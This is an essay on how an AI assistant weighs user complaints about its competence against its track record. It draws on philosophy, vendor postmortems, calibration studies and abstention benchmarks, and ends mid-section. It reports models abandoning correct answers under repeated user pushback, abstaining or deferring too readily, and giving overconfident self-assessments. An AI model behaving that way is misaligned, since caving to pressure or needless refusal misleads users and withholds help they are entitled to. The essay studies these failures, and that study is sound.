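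Self-doubt of this kind could go on forever, since the corrected figure is itself open to doubt. Roush answers that one may apply the rule again only with new evidence about one's reliability. An assistant that has moved from 90% to 82% would need to know how often it is right after that same correction, and it will rarely have a record of that. So if a user writes "you are bad at tax law" five times without a new example, the assistant should count the complaint as evidence only once.

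Titelbaum (2015), in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, defends the opposite view, that someone who has reasoned correctly should not yield to disagreement. He imagines Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic and know it. They work on the same problem, and Greg gets it right while Ben makes a mistake. Then they learn that they disagree. Titelbaum holds that Greg should remain just as confident in his answer.

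Titelbaum argues that Greg shouldn't yield to a thousand expert mathematicians, and therefore shouldn't yield to Ben, his equal, either. This reverses the obvious objection, which is that Greg would surely have to yield to the experts, and that one equal differs from them only in degree. If Greg deferred to the experts, he would come to believe that the problem had required the wrong answer all along. That is a false belief about what rationality requires, and Titelbaum argues that such a belief can never be rational. He derives this from a principle most philosophers accept, that it is irrational to hold a belief while also believing that one's situation forbids it.

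The difficulty is that Ben feels just as sure as Greg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a pilot, Aisha, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying at an altitude where lack of oxygen impairs pilots' reasoning without their feeling it, and where they get such calculations right only half the time. Her calculation happens to be correct, but relying on it to cross the Pacific would still be reckless. She can't argue that she must be unimpaired because her figures support her conclusion, since the figures come from the reasoning that is in doubt. An assistant makes the same circular argument if it dismisses the complaint because it reread its own working and found it convincing.

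Recalibration can also disregard how well someone reasoned. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If confidence should match reliability, each should be 60% confident, and Anton's better reasoning makes no difference. Under Roush's rule, their initial confidence determines the size of the correction, so how they read the evidence still matters. But if they start equally confident and have the same track record, they still end up equally confident in opposite conclusions.

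An assistant can often avoid the dispute by getting new evidence on the tax question, such as by looking up the statute or running the figures through a calculator. Under both views, that evidence can settle the matter. When the assistant can't check, Roush's rule is the better guide, because an assistant that can't tell whether it is in Greg's position or Ben's can't follow the advice to stand firm only when right.

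### The best case for the complainant

The domain record often outweighs a user's complaint because it covers more cases. A user can overcome this by pointing to a specific error. If someone writes "You used a threshold of $10,000, but the form for this year says $12,000," the claim can be checked against the form, and neither side's reputation matters. If the threshold on the form is $12,000, the answer was wrong, however many other tax questions the assistant has got right. A complaint also carries more weight in an untested domain, as the drop from 0.84 to 0.792 shows. The record is least useful when the service has recently changed, because it describes the service before the change.

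Events at Anthropic in August and September 2025 are a good test of that last possibility. Users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model, described in its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code, and the other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the routing error far more common, and negative reports jumped the same day. At the worst hour, on August 31, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

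Anthropic's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", according to a company passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. One reason the company gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The users' reports were hard to interpret because the faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company calling the reports a "confusing mix" that pointed to no single cause.

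A fault can also be hard to detect in average accuracy even when it seriously affects some users. If a fault lowers accuracy from 84% to 64% on the requests it affects, average accuracy falls by less than a fifth of a point when it affects 0.8% of requests, and by only 3.2 points when it affects 16%. A tester who asked 250 questions before the fault began and 250 after would need a difference of more than six points to rule out chance. But the routing error was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A user could therefore experience the full 20-point drop for a whole conversation while most others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Users who complained and users who saw no problem could both be describing their own experience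 accurately.

The complaints also helped with the repair. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for "detailed community reports" that had helped it isolate the bugs. It also began running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code again complained of a decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product. In March, the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning before answering. Later that month, a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short reduced the quality of its code.

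The evaluations detected the effects of some of these changes better than others. Internal tests had shown that the lower reasoning setting made the model slightly less capable, and Anthropic had accepted this in exchange for faster answers, so users were disagreeing with that decision more than with the measurement. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, revealed a 3% drop on one of them. The memory bug got past code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic says that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. According to Fortune (2026), however, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses during those weeks.

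Both episodes show that many users can be right when the evaluations find nothing. They don't show how often this happens, because companies publish postmortems when complaints turn out to be justified, not when they come to nothing. The users were also better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Anthropic had to deny in 2025 that it lowers quality when demand is high, and it attributed the problems to the bugs alone. The complaints weren't about a particular domain either. Claude's record in law or chemistry was as accurate as before for requests that reached a working server, but wrong for the rest.

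### When each source should prevail

When estimating its average accuracy in a domain, the assistant should give more weight to a record of a few hundred questions than to a single complaint if the record is recent, comes from the same version of the model and the same product, and includes questions like the user's. For the user who got three wrong answers, the estimate would fall from 0.82 to about 0.81. The record deserves less weight if the user's work is open-ended and the test had short questions with fixed answers.

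An assistant should believe the user over the domain record about whether a particular answer was wrong if an independent source supports the user. It should also give the complaint more weight than the record on a narrow topic that the test left out, especially if the errors share a cause. If no one has tested the domain, the assistant should give even a few failures real weight, but it should first find out how many questions the user asked.

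A sudden rise in complaints from many users should prompt a new test, whatever an older evaluation found. The complaints can't replace that test, because their number also depends on how many people use the product, how readily they write in and what they have recently read about it. An operator who can see the logs can notice such a rise, but the assistant generally can't from one conversation. It should therefore take an operator's warning that tax answers have recently got worse more seriously than the same warning from a user, if the operator says what it is based on.

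The assistant should favor its own view of the disputed answer only when that view rests on something outside its original reasoning, such as the text of the statute or a calculation by another method. It should give the least weight to its general impression of how good it is at tax, because models' self-reports are poor predictors of which subjects they are weak in.

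## What models do when they are told or shown that they are weak

A rational assistant would give little weight to an unsupported claim that it is weak and more weight to a series of checked failures, because the failures are more reliable evidence. But many models react strongly to unsupported contradiction or doubt, and some barely react to their own repeated failures.

### When another model disagrees

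Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, studied how a model revises an answer after receiving advice. Their main subject, Google's small model Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities. The researchers then asked each question again and added advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with Gemma, disagree or give no answer. Gemma could see its own first answer in half of the conditions. In the others the researchers hid it, which they could not have done with people, who remember their answers.

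The researchers took as confidence the probability that Gemma gave to its first answer, after calibrating these probabilities. They compared its confidence after the advice with the figure that Bayes' rule gives. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

The table shows how far Gemma's confidence was from the Bayesian figure on average, in percentage points:

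| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Without advice, Gemma had no new information. Its confidence was right on average when its first answer was hidden, but seeing the answer made it 21 points too confident. Seeing its answers also made Gemma less likely to change them. Across all kinds of advice, it changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it could not.

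On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, Gemma changed about three-quarters of the wrong answers that the researchers presented as its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. On the latitude question, it favored the visible answer because that answer was supposedly its own. This preference disappeared when the researchers told it that the answer came from a different model.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, contrary advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice raised it only 1.10 times as much. In the example above, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take Gemma from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch to the other answer. It switched even when the adviser was only 50% accurate, which is no better than chance on a question with two options. Gemma switched more often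 than not unless it was more than about 77% confident. Some of this switching was ordinary variation, because Gemma also changed some of its hidden answers without any advice.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also favored answers that they could see were their own. GPT-4o also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answers. The researchers couldn't check this for o1-preview because OpenAI doesn't reveal the probabilities that model assigns to its answers.

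Unlike this adviser, a user who says "you are bad at tax law" is judging a whole field instead of one answer, and has no stated accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the model tends to overreact to contradiction, but not how much a complaint about a domain would affect it.

### Roles that imply weakness

Operators often give an assistant a role, and some roles imply that it is good or bad at something. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested three models from the first half of 2024, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on science questions in batches of ten. The models answered as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and separately estimated how many of the ten answers would be right. All three gave higher estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman, although their accuracy was about the same in every role.

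To get the estimate, the researchers described a third person, "A", as an expert or a layman and asked how many questions A would get right. A low number is a sensible answer for a layman, so the model may have been answering the question as worded rather than believing whatever the role implied about its own ability.

Another experiment in the same paper is more convincing because the prompt addressed the model itself. It cast the model as a person of a certain race, gender and age and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every role, though their accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's confidence stayed much closer to its accuracy. An operator who tells an assistant to act as a trainee may therefore get confidence figures that are too low, and should check calibration with that instruction in place.

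A role can also affect how easily a model changes a correct answer when challenged. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, instructed six models to behave as if they had low self-esteem, then argued against their correct answers to yes-or-no questions in up to four messages. GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer on 16.0% of the general factual questions without the instruction and 35.5% with it. On medical questions, the rate rose from 57.1% to 75.1%.

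The instruction had much less effect on most of the other models, and in some cases made them more resistant. On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned slightly more correct answers with the instruction (58.5% instead of 54.7%), but Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned slightly fewer. Low self-esteem describes the model in general, so these results don't show what "you are bad at medicine" would do. They do suggest that the subject matters, because even without the instruction, the six models gave up correct answers on an average of 82% of the medical questions, compared with 57% of the factual ones. All six are old by late-2026 standards.

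### A sentence of doubt

Doubt can also change whether a model seeks help. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) gave reasoning models questions to either answer directly or pass to a search tool. They compared what a model did after a sentence expressing confidence in its answer with what it did after one expressing doubt, keeping everything else the same. Neither sentence contained evidence about whether the answer was right.

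All nine small and medium-sized open models used the tool more after the sentence of doubt on both sets of questions, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference was between 53 and 70 points for two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that further training can also shift a model's stated confidence, but here one sentence was enough to change what the models did.

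Using the tool more often helps if the model uses it on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Saxena and Upadhyay had each model answer every question without the tool. They counted a changed decision as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it got wrong alone, or switched to answering directly on one it got right. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, only 2 points more than if the changes had fallen on questions at random. The random baseline is below 50% because most of the changes were towards the tool, while the models could answer most of the questions without it.

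There were exceptions. On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B beat chance by 18.8 points, while Gemma 4 E2B, another small model, did 7.9 points worse than chance. The models also failed to use some relevant information they had. Before the researchers added any sentence, the models already used the tool slightly more on questions they would get wrong than on those they would get right, by a median of 5.6 points.

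A model isn't always wrong to search more after being told it may be weak, since an operator might welcome the extra searching even if much of it is unnecessary. The study recorded only whether the models tried to use the tool, without running the search, so we can't tell whether their final answers would have improved. But it does show that greater caution after a claim of weakness is poor evidence that a model has recognized where it is weak.

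### Nine contracts and a record of failures

Barkan and colleagues tested how models respond to better evidence, namely their own successes and failures. They first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, without giving any feedback, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks separately. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that no model could solve a task before estimating its chance of success.

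The prompt warned the models that failing a task they had expected to solve would have serious consequences. They were still overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Claude models, where the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at telling the tasks apart.

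In the second experiment, the models acted as contractors who received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Across the 512 sequences of offers, which covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, the model could solve half of the tasks. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. Its earlier offers, decisions, programs and results stayed in the conversation.

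A model that accepted every offer would break even on average, and so would one that declined every offer. A model with perfect self-knowledge would earn an average of $4.50 over the nine offers. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective as they gained experience, and their profits rose substantially. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which is the right proportion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Being more capable didn't guarantee learning, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

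All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates still above 50% after eight offers. That isn't necessarily irrational, because eight results are not much evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident at first and gives that estimate the weight of 20 earlier tasks. If it then succeeds four times and fails four times, the beta-binomial calculation lowers its estimate only to 20/28, or 71%. But a model that moved by just one point would have to give its first estimate the weight of more than 230 tasks, which is harder to defend when that estimate turned out to be badly wrong.

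The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer offers. They became only slightly better at telling good offers from bad ones. Declining offers at random would not have helped, because half of the remaining offers would still be bad. But a model that accepts 60% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't earns ten cents per offer. The Sonnet models could already rank tasks to some extent, and they made better use of this ability after failing. They had learned that they fail often but not much about which tasks they fail, and there may have been little more to learn from at most eight varied examples.

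The result is also harder to interpret because the models were instructed to remember their failures and told that failing an accepted contract "indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious in the future!" A model that failed was therefore both told and shown that it was weak. These instructions were there from the start, so they can't alone explain why the Sonnet models became more selective over time. But the models may have reacted to failure because they were instructed to, and might have reacted less if they had seen only the results.

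### Confidence during a long task

The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues gave models evidence that they had to interpret for themselves. Ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix problems in real software, with up to 70 actions on each of 499 tasks. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected these estimates to improve as the model learned more about the task.

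Most models' estimates of their own success did not improve as they worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became clearly less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they failed, so their estimates separated successes from failures better in the early steps and worse in the later ones. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

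The Sonnet models had responded well to failure in the contract experiment, where they received an explicit message that their program was wrong, but in a long task they had to notice for themselves that things were going badly. An assistant may therefore learn more from a user who reports a specific wrong answer than from hours of its own unsuccessful work.

Kaddour and colleagues ran a similar study in February 2026 with newer models and harder programming tasks. When the models reviewed finished code, they were still far too confident:

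| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

During the tasks, however, these models became less confident, whereas the earlier Claude models had become more confident. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three-quarters was done, which left it underconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also became less confident, but they lost about as much confidence on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop gave almost no warning of failure. The studies also differ in their tasks and methods, so newer training may not explain the change of direction.

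Asking the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, did reduce overconfidence, by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence about as much on working code (11 points) as on faulty code (12 points), so the request only made it more pessimistic. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its confidence by 8 points on working code and 16 on faulty code, which suggests that it was finding real problems, though with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance. Neither request included the models' results on earlier tasks, so the study doesn't show whether newer models learn more from failure than those in the contract experiment.

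### How the form of the evidence changes its weight

An operator could give an assistant its record in a domain as either a list of 200 results or a summary of them, and a rational assistant would treat the two as equally strong evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this in *Same Answer, Different Future*, using coin tosses because the correct estimate is known exactly. They showed nine open models either a written-out series of 64 tosses or just the number of heads and tails. Then they added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. From this they calculated how much weight, measured in tosses, the model had given the original evidence.

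The answer should always be 64. Depending on the model, models treated the series as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as worth between 9 and 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. The smaller models gave a summary about the same weight whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. Such a model might give similar weight to a record of three failures in three questions and a record of 164 right answers in 200.

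Writing out the number of heads and tails first is a simple partial remedy. When a reasoning step did this, the 64 tosses were worth between 58 and 67 in either form. The model then relied on the written numbers even if they were wrong, so somebody has to check the count. An operator who adds a domain record to an assistant's instructions could ask it to state how many answers were right and how many were wrong before it judges a complaint.

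Telling models which of their answers were wrong can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked six open models whether words from earlier in a conversation had come from the model or from the user. Without feedback, the models recognized 38% of their own words and 76% of the user's. When the researchers told them after each answer whether it was right, they recognized about 57% of each. Feedback corrected the models' tendency to attribute words to the user, but their overall accuracy stayed the same, and their confidence became a worse predictor of whether they were right.

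### Why the same model can be overconfident and too yielding

The latitude experiment suggests how a model can be too sure of itself and still give in too easily. Seeing its own answer raises the model's confidence, and being contradicted lowers it too far. Before anyone objects, only the first effect is present, so the model is overconfident. After an objection, the two effects partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time if it could see that answer and 85% of the time if it couldn't.

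In an ordinary chat the assistant can see its earlier answer, so a single objection may leave its confidence roughly where it should be. Repeated objections are more dangerous. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of one of two possible answers, and a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The assistant's confidence should fall to 79% and stay there if the user only repeats the objection. If the assistant counts each repetition as new evidence, its confidence falls to 62% after the second message and 41% after the third, and it changes its answer. This may partly explain why the models that Huang and colleagues tested gave up so many correct answers over several messages.

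Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models overreact to contradiction because developers train them on human ratings, which may reward deference. But deference alone would also make a model give too much weight to agreement, and Gemma gave agreement roughly the right weight. The researchers therefore argue for two separate mechanisms, a tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer and an oversensitivity to contradiction.

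The models in the contract experiment were overconfident before they had written anything, so seeing its own answer can't fully explain a model's overconfidence. Newer models also aren't always more confident in their own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 points more confident in its own code than in another model's, while Gemini 3 Pro was 19 points more confident in GPT's code than in its own. Both were overconfident whether they were judging their own code or another model's.

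When an assistant's confidence drops from 95% to 40% after a complaint, the user learns little about whether the answer is correct. The original 95% was probably too high, and 40% may be too low.

Most of this evidence comes from older models. The studies of contrary advice, roles and persuasion used models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The coin-toss and search-tool studies included open models from 2026, which were still poor at matching their reactions to the evidence. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so developers have to test current assistants themselves to learn how they react.

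### A test that a developer can run

For the test, the developer uses the assistant's domain records to choose one domain where it is strong and one where it is weak. The developer then gives it new questions from both, once after a message saying that it is bad at that domain and once after a neutral message of similar length. This makes four conditions, with the claim false in the strong domain and true in the weak one. The neutral message is needed because any added text can affect the results. In the study by Saxena and Upadhyay, a sentence that expressed neither confidence nor doubt changed one model's rate of using the tool by 31 points on one set of questions.

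The developer should measure accuracy, confidence and abstention in separate runs. If the assistant may decline questions, its accuracy can rise because it skips the hard ones, so the accuracy run should require it to answer every question. Asking for confidence can also change behavior. Huang and colleagues found that models gave in to persuasion sooner when they had to state their confidence along the way.

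Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, give another reason to keep the measures separate. Gemma 3 27B declined fewer questions when they strengthened its internal activity linked to confidence, and more when they weakened it. In all four models they analyzed, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after they accounted for the probability the model gave to its answer. But stated confidence predicted whether the answer was right less well than that probability did. A claim of weakness could therefore make an assistant decline more questions without its ability changing.

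Suppose that the assistant from the earlier calibration example, which was too confident in organic chemistry and not confident enough in contract law, gives these results:

| Domain | Message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Neutral | 95% | 90% | 2% |
| Contract law | "You are bad at this" (false) | 95% | 75% | 15% |
| Organic chemistry | Neutral | 82.5% | 90% | 2% |
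| Organic chemistry | "You are bad at this" (true) | 82.5% | 75% | 15% |

The claim has made the assistant more cautious without making it better at judging itself. Its confidence falls by 15 points in both domains, from 7.5 points too high to 7.5 points too low in chemistry, and from 5 points too low to 20 points too low in contract law. It declines 130 more of the 1,000 contract law questions. If it picks them at random, it would have got about 124 of them right. The run in which it had to answer every question shows whether the ones it declines are the ones it gets wrong.

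The key figure, which is zero here, is the fall in confidence after the true claim minus the fall after the false one. A positive figure means the assistant distinguishes the two claims to some extent. Using the same questions in all conditions makes small changes easier to detect. If a claim turns 30 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. With a different 1,000 questions for each message, the margin would be about three points. The developer should repeat the test with several pairs of domains and several wordings, because the domains in a single pair could differ in more than the assistant's ability.

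A result of zero is forgivable if the assistant has no information about how good it is in either domain, because it can't tell which claim is false. The developer should therefore repeat the test with the assistant's record in each domain included in its instructions. If the assistant can see that it got 570 of 600 contract law questions right, but still lowers its confidence by 15 points because a user says it is bad at contract law, it is ignoring the better evidence.

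## Deciding whether to answer, check or abstain, and what to tell the user

The tax complaint lowered the assistant's estimated accuracy to 0.814 if it had a domain record and to 0.792 if it had none. Whether the assistant should act differently depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

### When to answer unaided

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one costs L, and abstention (declining to answer) is worth 0. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is

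p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if p is greater than

L / (1 + L).

If a right answer saves the user $50 in accountant's fees and a wrong one loses them $50, L is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Barkan and colleagues' work contracts also had even stakes. If a wrong answer leads to a $200 penalty instead, L is 4 and the threshold is 0.8. If the penalty is $450, L is 9 and the threshold is 0.9.

At L = 4, the complaint changes the decision for the assistant without a tax record, because its estimate falls from 0.840 to 0.792, below the threshold. The assistant with a record stays above the threshold at 0.814 and should still answer. At L = 1 both should answer, and at L = 9 both should have abstained even before the complaint. A single complaint therefore matters only when the estimate is close to the threshold, and even then a follow-up question can reverse the decision. If the user turns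 out to have also had seven right answers, the estimate without a record rises to 0.817, and the assistant should answer.

Abstaining can be worth more or less than zero. A user who has to file tonight and has nobody else to ask loses something when the assistant declines. If that loss is 0.5, the threshold at L = 4 drops to 0.7. If the user can easily call a good accountant, and declining and referring them is worth 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.9.

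The estimates are also averages over all tax questions, but the assistant decides about one question at a time. Suppose its 81.4% accuracy is the average of 95% on the half of the questions where it is confident and 67.8% on the rest. At L = 4, answering everything is worth 0.07 per question, while answering only the confident half is worth 0.375.

### Why checking often beats both deference and dismissal

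An assistant that can look up a statute or run a calculation has a third option. Suppose that checking makes it 95% likely to be right and costs 0.1 in time and fees. The table gives the expected value per question:

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Threshold | Answer unaided, tax record (0.814) | Answer unaided, no record (0.792) | Check, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
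| 4 | 0.8 | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −0.86 | −1.08 | 0.40 |

An assistant that accepts the complaint and stops answering scores 0 in every row, while one that dismisses it and keeps answering gets the scores in the third or fourth column. Checking scores higher than either at all three stakes, whether or not the assistant has a record, so it can decide what to do without first settling whether it is bad at tax law.

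More generally, checking beats answering unaided if it costs less than

(q − p)(1 + L),

where q is the probability of being right after the check. Checking is least useful when mistakes are cheap. At L = 1, a check that cost 0.3 would lower the value for the assistant with a record from 0.63 to 0.60. At L = 4, having the 0.1 check available raises the bar for answering unaided from 0.8 to 0.93. The assistant in the earlier example should answer its confident half directly and check the rest, which is worth 0.70 per question.

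A check helps only if it can catch the mistake. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tried asking a model the same question three more times. They gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. All three new answers repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement among the answers also predicted correctness less well than the confidence the models stated with their first answer, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790 compared with 0.956 and 0.937. Asking again draws on the same faulty memory, so a useful check on a tax answer needs an outside source, such as this year's form.

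The study also found that stated confidence depends partly on how it is requested, so an assistant shouldn't apply the threshold too rigidly. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for confidence, for instance by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The two tax estimates are only about two points apart, which is less than the average shift from rewording. An assistant should treat confidence near the threshold as a reason to check.

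### How current models choose between guessing and abstaining

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether models answer or abstain, developed for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates language models. The original version has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and business. Models get no tools, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is about the heating value of a type of coal product and the correct answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

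The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the decision rule with L = 1. Most benchmarks count only correct answers (L = 0), so even a wild guess is worth making. Jackson and colleagues cite an argument that this encourages models to guess. Their own index can reward declining too often, since a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested.

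Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, at 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which people easily misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted),

so it leaves out every question that the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The table compares three models. The last three columns, and the hallucination rate for Fable 5.1, are calculated from the rounded published figures.

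| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers marked right or wrong | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 58% | −6 | −71 |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 56% | −10 | −159 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | about 73% | 26% | 43 | −29 |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three, yet more than half of its definite answers are wrong because it can answer so few questions correctly. Fable 5.1 rarely declines, but about three in four of its definite answers are right, so a user who told it "you hallucinate 73% of the time" would be misusing the figure. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, 1%, so it must decline or only partly answer nearly every question it can't answer correctly.

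The last column shows that a model can score well at L = 1 and still not be cautious enough for higher stakes. If each wrong answer lost four times as many points as a correct one gained, Fable 5.1 would score lower on these questions than a model that abstained on all of them. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1 because the prompt didn't tell the models how heavily wrong answers would be penalized. An operator whose users face tax penalties can state in the assistant's instructions how heavily to weigh a wrong answer against a correct one, then test whether the assistant abstains more often and on the right questions.

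Models can become less prone to guessing without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a drop in accuracy. By November, the company was using a new version of the test with 3,000 questions. The company's overall index counted accuracy and hallucination rate separately and gave accuracy twice as much weight (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

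The balance between knowledge and guessing also varies by domain. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Artificial Analysis now colors domain scores from green for the best model in a domain to red for the worst. Because the colors compare models with each other, users can't tell from a green result in law how often the model is right there. Operators can't easily measure this with the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis has made public, which Jackson and colleagues consider too few for reliable results by domain.

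### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a document describing the character it wants the model to have. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, to admit when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". The first requirement matters as much as the last, because a model that is 95% sure when the evidence doesn't justify it misleads the user even if it reports its confidence accurately.

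The document warns against responding to a complaint by simply agreeing or by becoming overcautious. It treats deliberately vague answers given to placate someone as dishonest, which would cover Claude agreeing that it is bad at tax law just to calm an angry user. It also lists poor answers to legal and financial questions "out of excessive caution" among the things Anthropic doesn't want, and says an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. In the decision rule, this means that abstaining can have negative value. If Claude does only part of a task, it should say so rather than pass off weaker work as its best.

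The constitution discusses uneven abilities in general terms. Askell and colleagues describe AI systems as often "strange and non-robust along many dimensions", in ways that are hard to anticipate. That gives Claude a reason to take a report of a surprising weakness seriously, but Claude can't infer from it whether tax, for example, is one of its weak domains. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety or "self-flagellation", partly because fear of failure distorts judgment.

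OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since revised, treats expressing uncertainty mainly as a way to limit harm. For cases in which a model understands a task but carries it out badly, for example by giving the wrong dose of a medicine, its remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. If an instruction is beyond the model's abilities, OpenAI wants the model to say so and then follow the rest. A model that can calculate a tax bill but not a foreign tax credit should therefore do the first and clearly mark the second as missing.

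These passages support telling the user about a real weakness, but they leave the assistant to judge how likely a mistake is and how much it would matter.

### What the user does with the uncertainty

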